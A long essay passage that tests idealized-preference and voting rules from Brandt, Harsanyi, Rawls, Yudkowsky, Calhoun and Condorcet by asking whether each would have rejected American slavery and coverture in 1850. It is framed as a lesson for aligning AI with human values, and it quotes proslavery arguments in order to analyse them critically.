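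For coverture, the most important change would have been to give women half the seats and let women choose who filled them. Wives would still have depended on their husbands for support, so they could not have spoken entirely freely, but most could have taken part without the dangers an enslaved delegate would have faced. Such an assembly would probably have agreed that a wife should keep her property, and quite possibly her earnings. Whether it would have supported full equality is much harder to predict. If Stanton and colleagues were right that most women had no settled view, discussion could have changed more minds on coverture than on slavery, in either direction.

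## Would idealized preferences have rejected both institutions?

A Virginia delegate in 1832 had property at stake, heard from no enslaved person in the debate and had two weeks to decide. His vote may not show what he would have wanted with better information, more time or nothing to lose. A designer in 1850 could have used such idealized preferences without seating anyone in a legislature or protecting anyone from an owner's revenge. But he would have had to work out what people would want under conditions he imagined, and the result would depend on how much he imagined them changed.

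The table compares three ways of doing it.

| Idealization | What changes in the person | What stays the same |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full information | Beliefs become true and vivid, and reasoning becomes consistent | Wants that survive the correction, and the person's place in society |
| Extrapolation | Knowledge, speed of thought and character all develop, in company with other people | The starting psychology, and the person's own idea of what growing up would mean |
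| Impartial choice | The person no longer knows, or ignores, who they are | An interest in how life goes for whoever they turn out to be |

### Full information

Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), held that a desire is rational if it would survive what he called cognitive psychotherapy. In this process, a person thinks vividly and repeatedly about all the relevant information, and desires that depended on ignorance or confusion fade. Peter Railton gave a related account in 1986. In his example, a traveler named Lonnie feels ill and wants milk, not realizing that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to drink clear fluids, so on Railton's account clear fluids are good for him.

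Both accounts start with what is good for one person, and a planter's good could include keeping his slaves. He could know exactly what slavery did to them and still want the money. Railton moves from a person's good to morality by asking what would be rational if everyone's interests counted equally, but this requires impartiality as well as information.

The information Brandt counted included the accepted science of the person's own day and anything that public evidence supports, such as other people's testimony about themselves. In 1850 that testimony would have included the published accounts of people who had escaped slavery. But the science would have included Samuel Morton's skull measurements, which many readers took as proof that Black people were less intelligent. In March 1850 the Harvard naturalist Louis Agassiz told a scientific meeting in Charleston that the human races had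 separate origins. Learning the current science could have made a white Charlestonian more confident that slavery was justified.

### Which proslavery beliefs were mistakes?

If the designer could somehow have supplied only true information, several popular arguments for slavery would have collapsed. The 1840 census, for example, reported that about one in 162 Black people in the free states was insane or mentally disabled, compared with about one in 1,558 in the slave states. John C. Calhoun, then secretary of state, cited these figures in 1844 as evidence that freedom harmed Black people. Edward Jarvis, a Massachusetts doctor, had found that the census was badly wrong. It listed insane Black residents in some towns where it counted no Black residents, and the 133 people it listed as Black and insane in Worcester were white patients at the state hospital.

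When Congressman John Quincy Adams confronted Calhoun with the errors in the census, Calhoun answered that there were so many that they balanced out. Brandt could reply that Calhoun had heard the correction without really taking it in. That may be right, but Calhoun's answer suggests that the census was never the reason for his view.

Other people defended slavery without the racial science. In May 1850, the Presbyterian minister James Henley Thornwell preached the sermon *The Rights and the Duties of Masters* in Charleston to dedicate a church built for Black worshippers under white control. He rejected the theory of separate origins as false science and an insult to God. He told the white audience that the Black man shared their blood and humanity, and added, "We are not ashamed to call him our brother."

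Thornwell's defense of slavery relied on other premises. He defined slavery as a duty to work for someone else's benefit without a contract, and compared it to the position of children, apprentices and criminals. He thought people's rights came from their duties, and that their duties depended on the position God had placed them in. In his view, a slave therefore had every right he needed to do a slave's duty and save his soul. He called slavery part of the curse that sin had brought into the world, rather than something good in itself, and thought it would be as hard to remove as poverty and disease.

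This table sorts some common proslavery beliefs by whether true information could have corrected them.

| Belief | Would true information have removed it? |
| --- | --- |
| Black people are a separate and less capable species | Yes |
| Freedom drives Black people insane | Yes |
| Enslaved people are content | Yes |
| Emancipation leads to massacre | Largely, since the British West Indies had freed about 800,000 people without one |
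| Emancipation will cost planters money | No, because it was often true |
| The Bible allows slavery, so it can't be wrong in itself | Only if the information settled what the Bible meant and what authority it had |
| People owe obedience according to their station | No |
| White people's interests matter more | No |

Full information might still have changed what Thornwell wanted. His definition of slavery leaves out the sale of children, and he praised Spanish law for protecting slave families and Roman practice for letting slaves become scholars. If he had vividly imagined an auction that split up a family, he might have pressed South Carolina to recognize slave marriages and ban such sales. This would have been a real improvement, but it would have fallen short of grade 3 (abolition where slavery existed).

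Making Thornwell's views more consistent could have pushed him in either direction. He argued that a citizen's rights can't come from being human, "for then they would belong to women and children". Someone who noticed the parallel between slaves and women could conclude that both deserved a citizen's rights. Thornwell took it for granted that women didn't have them and concluded that slaves needn't have them either. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, make the related point that expected utility theory, the standard account of consistent choice under uncertainty, doesn't settle which preferences are morally acceptable. By that theory's standard, a planter who always prefers more slaves to fewer is consistent.

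Better information, like deliberation, would have had to persuade perhaps another fifth of white Americans before most of the whole population favored abolition. That seems possible, because most white Americans owned no slaves and many had been told falsehoods about emancipation. In 1857 Hinton Rowan Helper, a white North Carolinian, used census figures to argue that slavery kept Southern whites who owned no slaves poor. But he also wanted freed people sent out of the country. Informed self-interest could have led many white Southerners to support grade 3 but still oppose grade 4, legal equality.

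Coverture probably depended less on factual errors. Some men underestimated women's ability to manage property, despite good evidence from widows who ran farms and shops. Some also predicted that separate property would ruin marriages, which experience in the states that had tried it could have disproved. Better information would therefore have weakened support for husbands' control of property and probably earnings. It would have done less to change the belief, shared by many wives, that God had made the husband head of the household. Wives whose preferences had adapted to coverture might have changed their minds if they had seen the alternatives vividly, but nobody can say how many.

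### Would a better Aristotle have condemned slavery?

Aristotle was extremely intelligent and studied ethics for years, yet he defended slavery. In 2018 the philosopher Nigel Pleasants asked whether moral enhancement, meaning a treatment that strengthens capacities such as empathy and fairness, would have made Aristotle see that slavery was wrong.

Pleasants thinks not, because in his view Aristotle's mistake didn't come from a lack of these capacities. Slavery was so much a part of Greek life that decent people could treat individual slaves kindly without seeing the institution as something to reject. In earlier work, he argued that moral arguments against slavery had little effect until people could see a practical alternative, which for the abolitionists was wage labor.

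If Pleasants is right, an idealization that improves people one at a time may leave them supporting whatever everyone around them takes for granted. But by 1850, unlike in Aristotle's time, abolitionists had been making their case for decades, and Kentuckians had a practical alternative to slavery just across the Ohio River. His account therefore gives some reason to think that better information and more empathy would have changed more minds in 1850 than in ancient Athens.

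Gregory of Nyssa, a bishop in what is now Turkey, is a counterexample. Around 379 CE, he condemned slavery itself in a sermon, although every large society he knew of practiced it. His case shows that a person could reach that conclusion without seeing a practical alternative. Few others followed him, so a designer who idealized a whole population's preferences would have needed to know whether most people would end up agreeing with Gregory or with Aristotle.

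Coverture in 1850 was closer to Aristotle's case. Americans had never lived in a place where husband and wife were legal equals, because no such place existed. A wife could picture keeping her own wages, as a single woman did, far more easily than a marriage between equals. Pleasants's argument suggests that individual improvement would have raised support for the lower grades more than for full equality.

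### Growing up together

A more ambitious idealization would change people's characters as well as their beliefs. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) proposed that a very powerful AI should first work out what humankind would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. The AI would then act where these wishes agreed.

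In one of his examples, a man named Fred decides to kill Steve. Fred says Steve is a danger to others, but his real reason is hatred. He also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. The AI can see all this and predicts that a later Fred would be horrified by the plan, so it doesn't count the killing as what Fred really wants.

Some slaveholders resembled Fred. They profited from slavery while saying it was for the slaves' own good, and they believed that greed was no excuse for harming anyone. If they had become the people they wished to be, they might have given up slavery. But Thornwell's ideal was a master who paid what he owed, never exceeded his authority and taught his slaves the gospel. Living up to that ideal would have made him kinder, but he would still have held slaves.

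Idealizing preferences far enough might have changed the answer. Thornwell said that slavery would disappear once human beings were perfect, since there would be no bondage in heaven. But he denied that this had any bearing on South Carolina, because rules for perfect people might not suit sinners. Railton's version of idealization partly answers this objection, because in his example an informed Lonnie advises the actual Lonnie about his actual situation. An idealized Thornwell would have had to decide what should happen in Charleston in 1850, but it isn't obvious that he would have recommended immediate abolition.

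Yudkowsky wanted strong, settled preferences among these developed selves to count for more than weak, confused ones, rather than taking a simple majority vote. Enslaved people's preference for freedom was about as strong and settled as a preference can be. Yudkowsky also wanted preventing something to require less agreement than bringing it about. Abolitionists could have invoked this rule against slavery, but a slaveholder would have said that abolition was the drastic change and that the AI should heed his objection. Yudkowsky had second thoughts about building these rules into the starting design, because they might make it too hard to agree on better ones.

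He also worried that if only 20 percent of people turned out to care about fairness, the other 80 percent might vote to leave them out of the process, which he called "a real possibility". White Americans were 84 percent of the country in 1850, and most states had already done something similar to Black Americans. His proposal covers all of humanity, so white Americans alone would not have been a majority. But nobody knows what the world's developed opinion would have been either.

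The designer must also choose what growing up "together" means. Planters and enslaved people could go on living as owner and property in the simulation, but then planters would have decades more practice in ignoring enslaved people's complaints. Or they could meet as equals, with no one able to sell anyone else. The planters would probably learn more that way, but the designer would have abolished slavery in the simulation before using it to decide whether slavery should be abolished.

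The result also depends on how long the simulation runs. Real history is only a rough guide, since it included a civil war, but its progress was not steady. By 1870 the Constitution banned slavery and forbade racial limits on voting. In Louisiana, Black voter registration then fell from about 130,000 in 1896 to about 1,300 in 1904. If white Americans' views followed a similar path in the simulation, stopping after 20 years would give a better answer than stopping after 54. The law of marriage changed more slowly. Women nationwide gained the constitutional right to vote on the same terms as men in 1920, but in 1974 a Louisiana husband could still mortgage the couple's jointly owned home without his wife's consent.

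Yudkowsky considers letting a "Last Judge" inspect the final result and switch the AI off if it looks terrible. To illustrate the problem with this, he imagines Americans from 1800 looking at the country in 2000. Many would have been appalled that the federal government had ended slavery everywhere. Even most abolitionists would have been disgusted by interracial marriage, and might have wondered whether abolition was worth it. A Last Judge from 1850 could easily have switched off an AI because it rejected slavery.

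### Harsanyi's lottery

The economist John Harsanyi proposed a more exact idealization in the 1950s. To make a moral judgment, someone who knows the facts imagines having an equal chance of being each person in society, with that person's circumstances and tastes. They then choose the arrangement with the best average outcome.

In the United States of 1850 this observer has a 13.8 percent chance of being enslaved. They also have about a 7.3 percent chance of belonging to a slaveholding household, since such households had about 1.7 million free members. Let *L* be what each enslaved person loses from slavery and *G* what each member of a slaveholding household gains. If nobody else is affected, slavery passes only when

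0.073 × *G* > 0.138 × *L*

or when *G* is more than about 1.9 times *L*.

A simple transfer of money would give the same figure. If slavery had only moved dollars from 3.2 million people to 1.7 million, each person in the second group would have gained about 1.9 times what each person in the first group lost, and total gains would have equaled total losses. But an extra dollar does more for someone who has almost nothing than for a planter. Enslaved people also lost things that no owner gained, such as the company of their children and safety from the whip. Both considerations make *L* larger compared with *G*, so the observer rejects slavery. A defender could answer that forced labor produced more than free labor would have, but the extra output would have had to be enormous to offset both effects.

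He could also argue that slavery benefited everyone who was free. If all free people gain equally, the observer has an 86.2 percent chance of gaining. The observer then rejects slavery if the loss to each enslaved person is more than about 6.2 times the gain to each free person.

Suppose slavery saved every free American $5 a year on cotton goods. That is a very generous assumption, since the total would be about $100 million, roughly the value of the country's whole cotton crop. Slavery would still fail if each enslaved person lost the equivalent of more than $31 a year. An owner could often hire out a grown man for $100 or more a year, and the man's lost wages were only part of the harm.

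Harsanyi's method therefore rejects slavery in the United States under any believable figures, but the margin depends on how many people are enslaved. The table assumes that all free people gain equally.

| Population | Enslaved share | Slavery fails if each enslaved person's loss exceeds each free person's gain by a factor of |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Delaware | 2.5% | 39 |
| United States | 13.8% | 6.2 |
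| Kentucky | 21.5% | 3.7 |
| South Carolina | 57.6% | 0.7 |

Someone enslaved in Delaware lost as much as someone enslaved in Kentucky. The loss has to be much bigger for the observer to object to slavery in Delaware only because the observer is less likely to be enslaved there. Delaware's free people surely didn't gain enough for slavery to pass this test, but the observer could still approve of terrible treatment if the victims were few enough.

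There were 5.37 white Americans for each Black American, so legal equality passes if each Black person gains more than 5.37 times what each white person loses. Access to courts, schools and the ballot mattered a great deal to people who lacked it, and it's hard to find much that most white people would have lost. But many white people would have said they hated the idea of Black neighbors voting. Harsanyi later excluded preferences based on malice, envy or resentment, which would help equality pass. The designer would still have had to decide which objections to equality were malicious, and white Northerners would have denied that theirs were.

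### Protecting the worst off

John Rawls argued in 1958 that the slaveholder's gain shouldn't be weighed against the slave's loss at all, because nobody could fairly ask another person to accept slavery. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971) he imagined people choosing the rules of their society behind a "veil of ignorance". They don't know their own position, and unlike Harsanyi's observer they can't rely on the odds. Rawls thought they would protect equal basic liberties first, then allow economic inequalities only if these helped the people with the least.

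These rules give the same result in Delaware as in South Carolina. Nobody behind the veil would accept any risk of being enslaved to make others richer. Equal basic liberties include the vote, so people behind Rawls's veil would also reach grade 4.

A defender of slavery in 1850 would have disputed who was worst off. Thornwell claimed that the usual complaints about slavery applied to any very poor workers, and that good laws could fix these problems more easily under slavery than in a crowded free country. George Fitzhugh of Virginia went further in 1854 and argued that free workers were worse off than slaves. If that had been true, protecting the worst off might have meant extending slavery. Accurate information would have refuted this argument. Irish immigrants who had fled the famine were among the poorest free people in the country, and there is no sign that they tried to become slaves.

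### Behind the veil as husband or wife

Coverture is a closer case under Harsanyi's method. There were as many husbands as wives, so the observer can't reject it on numbers alone and has to compare how much wives lost with how much husbands gained.

In a hypothetical group of ten couples, coverture makes little difference to nine, but gives each spouse in them a benefit of 1 because one person manages the property. In the tenth couple, the husband spends his wife's wages on drink. He gains 3 from this, and she loses more than he gains. The other nineteen people gain 21 in total, so coverture fails only if she loses more than 21. If the nine ordinary couples gain nothing, coverture fails because her loss is greater than her husband's gain.

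The second assumption is probably closer to the truth, at least for property. A couple who trusted each other could let the husband manage everything without a law that forced them to. A designer could also keep the husband's duty of support while ending his right to his wife's wages. Harsanyi's observer would very likely choose such an arrangement over coverture, which is enough for grades 1 and 2. Judging whether the observer would also choose equal rights over children and equal voting rights would require more guesswork about what husbands and wives would have gained or lost.

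Rawls's method is simpler, because its first test is whether people have equal basic liberties, and a wife under coverture did not. It reaches grade 4 if the people behind the veil don't know their sex. Rawls left sex off his original list of things they don't know, and he suggested thinking of them as heads of families. The philosopher Susan Moller Okin criticized this in 1989 because it hides injustice inside the family. In 1850 the husband was the legal head of nearly every married household, so a veil over heads of families would have let husbands choose the rules for wives.

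Both methods also depend on the designer including enslaved people and wives in the lottery as individuals. A lottery among free men couldn't reject either institution on behalf of enslaved people or wives. A designer faces the same choice about whom to include when counting votes, and impartiality among the people included doesn't determine who should be included.

### The golden rule

Nearly all Americans in 1850 claimed to accept a test of impartiality, the golden rule, which tells people to treat others as they would want to be treated. Abraham Lincoln used it against slavery several times. In a private note he wrote, "As I would not be a slave, so I would not be a master." In 1864 he accused Southern clergymen of quoting the rule while asking Christians to help them do to a whole race what they would not let anyone do to them.

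Thornwell had answered this argument in his 1850 sermon. He thought the abolitionists' version of the rule led to absurd results. A judge could never sentence a criminal, because in the criminal's place he would want to go free. A rich man would have to give a poor neighbor half his money, because in the neighbor's place he would want it. Thornwell concluded that the rule must refer to what would be "right and reasonable" to expect in the other person's situation. On this reading, masters should treat slaves as they would have a right to be treated if they were slaves themselves, which meant justly and kindly, but still as slaves.

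He had a point about the judge, because a rule that hands decisions to whoever would like a different outcome can't be right. But his own version assumes what he needed to prove. If the designer already thinks that slaves have no right to freedom, he will expect only decent food and fair punishment when he imagines himself as a slave.

Harsanyi's and Rawls's methods can answer the example of the judge without this assumption. Someone who didn't know whether they would be a thief or a victim could still want laws against theft, since the laws protect everyone and people can mostly avoid punishment by not stealing. The same person would have no such reason to accept a law that enslaves a baby because of who her mother is. Thornwell imagines people trading places within fixed stations, while people behind the veil choose which stations should exist. Rawls would have accepted part of the conclusion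 about the rich man that Thornwell found ridiculous.

Lincoln had made a similar argument in a note from around 1854. If a man may enslave anyone with darker skin, he wrote, then he must be a slave to the first person he meets whose skin is lighter than his own. He said the same of intelligence. Lincoln was applying the slaveholder's principle to the slaveholder himself, which didn't require first deciding what a slave deserves. A slaveholder could avoid the conclusion only by naming a principle that would never make him a slave, such as Thornwell's, that God had assigned people their places.

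The golden rule had less influence on arguments about coverture, partly because husbands could say that they already treated their wives as they would want to be treated in a wife's position. They could say this comfortably because most of them never expected to be in that position. A veil of ignorance that hid their sex would have removed that comfort. Lincoln's method would have removed it too, if someone had asked a husband whether he would give up his wages to any spouse who was better with money.

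### Thin and thick idealizations

A designer using idealized preferences faces a dilemma. A thin idealization, such as correcting factual errors, changes little and may leave the prejudice in place. Thornwell held more accurate views on racial science than some scientists of his day and still defended slavery. A thick idealization, which makes people impartial, compassionate and willing to treat everyone as equals, gives the right answer, but perhaps only because the designer built in equality from the start.

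When a correspondent worried that the majority might override some people's rights, Yudkowsky replied that writing those rights into the AI would amount to taking over the world, and that "predetermining the outcome makes it a farce". But a designer who followed this advice in 1850 would have had to accept that humanity's developed wishes might keep slavery.

Yudkowsky's thought experiment *Archimedes's Chronophone* shows why a designer shouldn't simply adjust the idealization until it condemns slavery. Someone speaks to Archimedes through a device that transmits the speaker's way of thinking instead of the words. If a modern person invents arguments for their own era's view of political rights, they are defending what their society already believes, so Archimedes hears arguments for the privileges of rich male landowners. In a shorter version, the LessWrong Wiki's *Chronophone*, "Women should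 have the vote" comes out as advice to install a virtuous tyrant. Likewise, if a South Carolina designer had adjusted his idealization until it gave the answer he was sure of, it would have approved of slavery.

Today's designers have a related problem when they use history to show that extrapolation works, because people normally judge moral improvement by today's values. *Value evolution* sets out the usual argument that morality has improved because people have become smarter and have brought their values into better agreement with each other. *Whither Moral Progress?* reports the objection that even a random walk would look like progress if judged by today's values, because its most recent steps would be the closest to them.

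The best reply is that the changes don't look random and that requiring impartiality isn't the same as requiring abolition. A random walk goes back about as often as it goes forward. Some countries brought slavery back, as France did in 1802 and Texas after leaving Mexico in 1836, but far more abolished it and kept it abolished. *Moral Teleology* argues that some mechanisms consistently push societies towards moral improvement. Railton described one in 1986. When a society ignores a group's interests, the group becomes discontented, and its resistance puts pressure on others to take those interests into account. If an idealization reproduced mechanisms like these, it could move people away from slavery without its designer having chosen that answer in advance.

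Impartiality is also a premise separate from the conclusion, since people can accept it and still disagree about what follows. Harsanyi's lottery gives a firm answer against slavery but leaves parts of coverture open. With different numbers, it could even have favored slavery, so the result depends on the numbers as well as on impartiality.

This reply works better for Harsanyi and Rawls than for extrapolation. The pressure Railton describes came from people who ran away, rebelled and organized. A simulation in which white Americans only read more and thought longer would leave out that pressure. One that included it would have to predict a century of conflict, and small differences in the starting conditions could change the result.

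People may also agree to an idealization because they expect it to prove them right. Researchers surveyed about 1,000 American online workers on seven ways of settling moral disagreements, including democracy, expert debate and thinking for a very long time. Most respondents expected the results to be a bit closer to their current views, and they expected the same in an imagined future where everyone was wise, well educated and well-meaning. More than 80 percent also thought they were unlikely to change their minds on a moral question in the next ten years.

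When told to assume that the wise future society had reached the opposite of their own view on abortion, respondents still favored six of the seven methods on average, so they weren't only backing methods they expected to favor their side. But they were not a representative sample, people tend to agree with whatever a survey suggests, and, as in the deliberative polls, nobody lost anything by answering.

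Thornwell might well have accepted the idea in principle. He told his audience that slaveholders could "quietly appeal" from the judgment of their own time to the "more impartial verdict" of people who had seen how the struggle ended. Yudkowsky tells a similar story in which terrorists building an AI agree to extrapolate everyone's wishes, including their enemies', because they are confident that people who thought for long enough would adopt the terrorists' religion. Frederick Douglass could have agreed to the same procedure as Thornwell, equally confident that it would support him.

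## Which of these rules could a designer have defended in 1850?

A designer in 1850 could not have recommended a rule because it reached today's verdict. He would have needed reasons that he and the people around him could already understand. How hard that would have been depends on what counts as defending a rule. A rule is *acceptable* if the people in power would have put up with it. It is *arguable* if it follows from premises people already used in public, whether or not they liked the conclusions. It is *justified* if there are good reasons for it, even if nobody in 1850 believed them.

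Hardly any rule that could have restricted slavery was acceptable to everyone in power. The delegates who wrote Kentucky's 1850 constitution objected even to an ordinary vote of white men, since they denied that the largest majority had absolute power over property. A designer who insisted on a rule that everyone in power accepted would have had to leave slavery in place.

Whether a rule was justified is harder to judge, because people in 1850 disagreed about which reasons were good, and Thornwell thought his were. We can still ask which rules a designer could have argued for at the time, and several writers had already published theories about who should have a say.

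### James Mill's exception

In his 1820 encyclopedia article *Government*, James Mill argued that anyone who has power over others will use it to make them serve him. He thought this desire had no limit, and that unchecked rulers would reduce most people to a condition at least as bad as that of slaves in the West Indies. He therefore argued for representative government, so that voters could remove their rulers.

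This seems to call for giving everyone a vote, starting with slaves. But Mill wrote that a country could leave out people whose interests were "indisputably included in those of other individuals". He meant children and women, since he thought almost every woman's interests were included in her father's or husband's. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *James Mill*, he publicly supported votes only for male heads of household over forty, though he was more democratic in private. His son, John Stuart Mill, later called the passage on women the worst paragraph his father ever wrote.

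William Thompson answered him at book length in 1825, in *Appeal of One Half the Human Race, Women*. Thompson, an Irish socialist, is the only person named on the title page. But he explained in the introduction that the ideas came from his friend Anna Wheeler, that she had written a few of the pages, and that the rest was their joint property. *Feminist Political Theory without Apology* (2020) treats the book as the work of both.

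Thompson and Wheeler pointed out that about half of all people are under 21 and about half of adults are women, so Mill's rule would give at most a quarter of people a direct say. Mill assumed that the men in this quarter would exploit each other if nothing stopped them, but would look after the other three-quarters without any check. Thompson and Wheeler thought this exception was so large that it undermined the rule, because if men could be trusted with unchecked power over women, Mill had no good reason to distrust kings.

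They also pointed out that Mill, by writing "almost all", had admitted that some women's interests were not included in any man's, yet he excluded those women anyway. Adult daughters were another problem for his argument. English law ended a father's control over his daughter when she came of age, though marriage put her back under a man's control. Ending the father's control would make little sense if he and his daughter had the same interests.

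Their neatest argument was that if a husband and wife really wanted the same things, her vote would protect him as well as his would protect her, so identical interests gave no reason to prefer his vote.

Slaveholders made a claim much like Mill's when they said that an owner would take good care of his slaves because they were valuable to him. Mill could hardly have agreed, because he had used West Indian slavery as his example of what unchecked power does. A designer who accepted Mill's premises and dropped his exception would have given enslaved people a vote.

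A designer in 1850 could still have left out children. Thompson and Wheeler thought that children lacked the knowledge and judgment to use a vote. They also denied that parents' interests included their children's, since the law had to protect children from their parents. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) suggests that small children and animals might need someone to represent them. The history of slavery and coverture is a good reason not to choose a representative who profits from controlling them.

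### Equal rights in print

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and politician, had already defended equal standing more directly. In a 1790 essay on admitting women to citizenship, he argued that people have rights because they can feel, form moral ideas and reason about them, and that women have the same rights as men because they can do all of this too. When others objected that pregnancy made women unfit for public duties, he replied that nobody took the vote away from men who had gout every winter. He added that anyone who votes against another person's rights, whatever that person's religion, color or sex, has given up his own.

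Americans could start from the Declaration of Independence, which says that all men are created equal. David Walker, a free Black writer in Boston, quoted it in 1829 and asked white Americans whether they understood their own language. In 1848 the Seneca Falls convention copied the Declaration's form and changed "all men" to "all men and women." Frederick Douglass, in his speech of July 5, 1852, accused the country of professing equality while keeping a seventh of its inhabitants in bondage.

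The women's rights convention held in Worcester, Massachusetts, in October 1850 came closest to putting a population count into words. More than a thousand people attended. The convention resolved that every adult who had lived in the country for a proper length of time and "is required to obey the law" was entitled to a voice in making it, and it called for equality before the law "without distinction of sex or colour". Harriet Taylor Mill reprinted the resolutions for British readers in *Enfranchisement of Women*.

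A designer could almost have used this principle as a specification. It includes women but not children, and it excludes people in Canton because American law didn't bind them. It includes enslaved people because the slave states required them to obey the law and punished them when they didn't. The wording doesn't completely settle whether to count by state or by nation. South Carolina's slave code mostly bound people in South Carolina, so a designer could have read the principle as calling for a separate vote there, which enslaved people would have won.

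Taylor Mill also argued from narrower premises that didn't depend on universal rights. Englishmen believed that taxation and representation should go together, and single women paid taxes. They believed that people should be tried by their peers, but a woman on trial faced a male judge and jury. A foreigner on trial could ask for a jury that was half foreign. This is a useful precedent for affected weighting, because foreigners could have half the seats even though they were far less than half of the population.

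She harshly criticized reformers who wanted rights only for their own group. The Chartists were a British movement that wanted the vote for working men, and she wrote that a Chartist who would deny it to women "is a chartist only because he is not a lord".

Some people rejected the premise of these arguments. In the Senate in 1848, John C. Calhoun denied that all men are born free and equal, arguing that only infants are born and infants are not free. Thornwell objected that women would then have a citizen's rights too, which he considered absurd. Five months after his sermon, the Worcester convention publicly demanded those rights for women.

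Most American politicians praised the Declaration every Fourth of July, and few outside the South wanted to say it was wrong. A designer could therefore have used it to argue for equal standing to a large part of the country, even though those people would never have found equal standing acceptable. The argument would have had no force for anyone who rejected the Declaration.

### Calhoun's concurrent majority

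Calhoun set out his own theory in *A Disquisition on Government*. He died in March 1850 and his editor published it the next year, but he had been making parts of the argument since the late 1820s. Like James Mill, he thought people with power would use it for themselves. He thought this was just as true of a majority, which could tax one part of the country to benefit another and keep winning elections.

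John C. Calhoun proposed asking each major interest in the community separately and acting only if all of them agreed. He called this the concurrent majority and compared it to a jury, whose members must reach a unanimous verdict and so have a reason to listen to each other.

Suppose the two interests are the free states and the slave states. Let *f* be the share of free people in the free states who support a measure, and *s* the share in the slave states. It passes only when

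*f* > 1/2 and *s* > 1/2

Abolition would have failed even if 90 percent of free people in the free states and 40 percent in the slave states had favored it, which is about 74 percent of the country's free people.

Minorities do need protection from majorities, so Calhoun's rule shouldn't be dismissed as an excuse for slavery. Since 1998, Northern Ireland's Assembly has required substantial support from both unionists and nationalists for some decisions. A designer who read Calhoun in 1851 would have found a more developed rule for protecting minorities than anything the abolitionists had written.

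Calhoun would give a group a veto because government might injure it more than others. No group in the country fitted that description better than enslaved people. He did not count them as an interest because he thought that liberty was a reward people had to earn and that they had not earned it. But his argument about the abuse of power does not depend on the victims being educated or enlightened. If anything, people whom the law kept from learning to read needed more protection.

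The rule could have protected slavery indefinitely or more or less ended it, depending on whether enslaved people also had a veto. A veto over new laws would have let slaveholders block abolition. Enslaved people could have used it to block laws such as the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850, but not to end slavery, which already existed. But Calhoun also allowed for a veto over how the government carried out existing laws. With that power, enslaved people could have stopped sheriffs and courts from returning runaways, and it's hard to see how slavery could have lasted long afterwards. Wives with the same veto could have stopped courts from enforcing a husband's claim to his wife's wages.

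### Condorcet's jury theorem

A rule can also be defended on the grounds that it tends to find the right answer. Robinson (2023), in *Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence*, calls this an epistemic solution because it treats people's opinions as evidence of the moral truth. She distinguishes it from seeking a fair compromise between opinions and from applying a moral theory directly.

Condorcet published the classic argument for it in 1785. His jury theorem assumes that a question has two possible answers, one of them right. An odd number of people, *n*, vote for what they think is right. Each has the same probability, *p*, of choosing correctly, and their votes are independent, which means that one person's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. The probability that the majority is right is then

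P = Σ C(*n*, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*)

where the sum runs over every *k* from (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*, and C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* voters out of *n*.

| Chance that each voter is right | Majority of 101 is right | Majority of 1,001 is right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 55% | 84% | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 45% | 16% | under 0.1% |

Under Condorcet's jury theorem, the majority of a large group is almost always right if each voter is slightly more likely to be right than wrong, and almost always wrong if each is slightly more likely to be wrong. To use the theorem in 1850, a designer had to know which kind of group he had, and he couldn't learn that from the vote. A planter would have said that most voters were good judges because most of them agreed with him.

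The designer did have some indirect evidence about whose moral judgment to trust, since public records already contradicted common claims about the dangers of emancipation. A group that is badly wrong about the facts of slavery may still be right about whether it is just, but the factual errors give some reason to doubt the group's moral judgment.

Condorcet himself warned that where prejudice is strong, an uninformed person may be more likely to be wrong than right, and that adding more such voters then makes the result worse.

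Prejudice also breaks the assumption of independence. If 51 of 101 voters vote as the same minister tells them, the majority is right exactly as often as the minister is, however the other 50 vote.

A more realistic case is a belief that nearly everyone shares. Suppose it helps voters on 60 percent of questions, giving each a 75 percent chance of being right, and misleads them on the other 40 percent, giving each a 25 percent chance. On average each voter is right 55 percent of the time, as in the top row of the table. But the majority in a group of 101 will be right almost every time the belief helps and wrong almost every time it misleads. Overall it is right about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for independent voters, and a million voters would do no better. Slavery was also not a question drawn at random, since everyone could see that white voters' feelings about race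 were involved.

These problems give a designer a reason other than rights to include enslaved people and women. White men in 1850 read the same party newspapers, heard the same sermons and often had the same interests, so they tended to make the same mistakes. Enslaved people knew things about slavery that the voters did not. Conitzer and colleagues make the same general point about AI, that diverse input reduces the chance of missing something important. But their argument that voting is accurate concerns questions of fact, and accuracy is a better reason to hear enslaved people's testimony than to give each of them exactly one vote.

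### Comparing the rules

This table shows how the main rules fare in all three senses. The last column depends on the moral premise that nobody should decide whether another person is property, or is subject to a husband, without giving that person at least an equal say.

| Rule | Acceptable to those in power? | Arguable from public premises? | Justified on the premise above? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
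| Majority of existing voters | Usually, but not to slaveholders when slavery was at stake | Yes, but the exclusions are hard to explain | No |
| Concurrent majority | To many Southern leaders, but not in the North | Yes | Only if enslaved people and wives have vetoes too |
| Population count | No | Yes, from the Declaration or the Worcester resolution | Partly, since others can still outvote the people enslaved |
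| Affected weighting | No | The idea is, but no particular weight | Yes for slavery, less clearly for coverture |
| Deliberation that includes everyone | No | Yes, from free speech and the right of petition | Yes, if everyone can speak safely |
| Correcting factual errors | Largely, until it threatened slavery | Yes | No, because it gives nobody a say |
| Impartial choice | As a sentiment, but not as a way to make law | Yes, from the golden rule | Partly, since it protects people without asking them |

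No rule in the table is both justified and acceptable to North and South. That is unsurprising, because a fair rule would have stopped the people in power.

A designer in 1850 could have defended affected weighting by citing slogans about taxation and the half-foreign jury, but would have had no public premise for counting each Black American's vote 3.3 times. Giving each side half the seats is a simpler rule, and the half-foreign jury lends it some support. In a vote on slavery, that rule would have produced deadlock if each side voted as a bloc.

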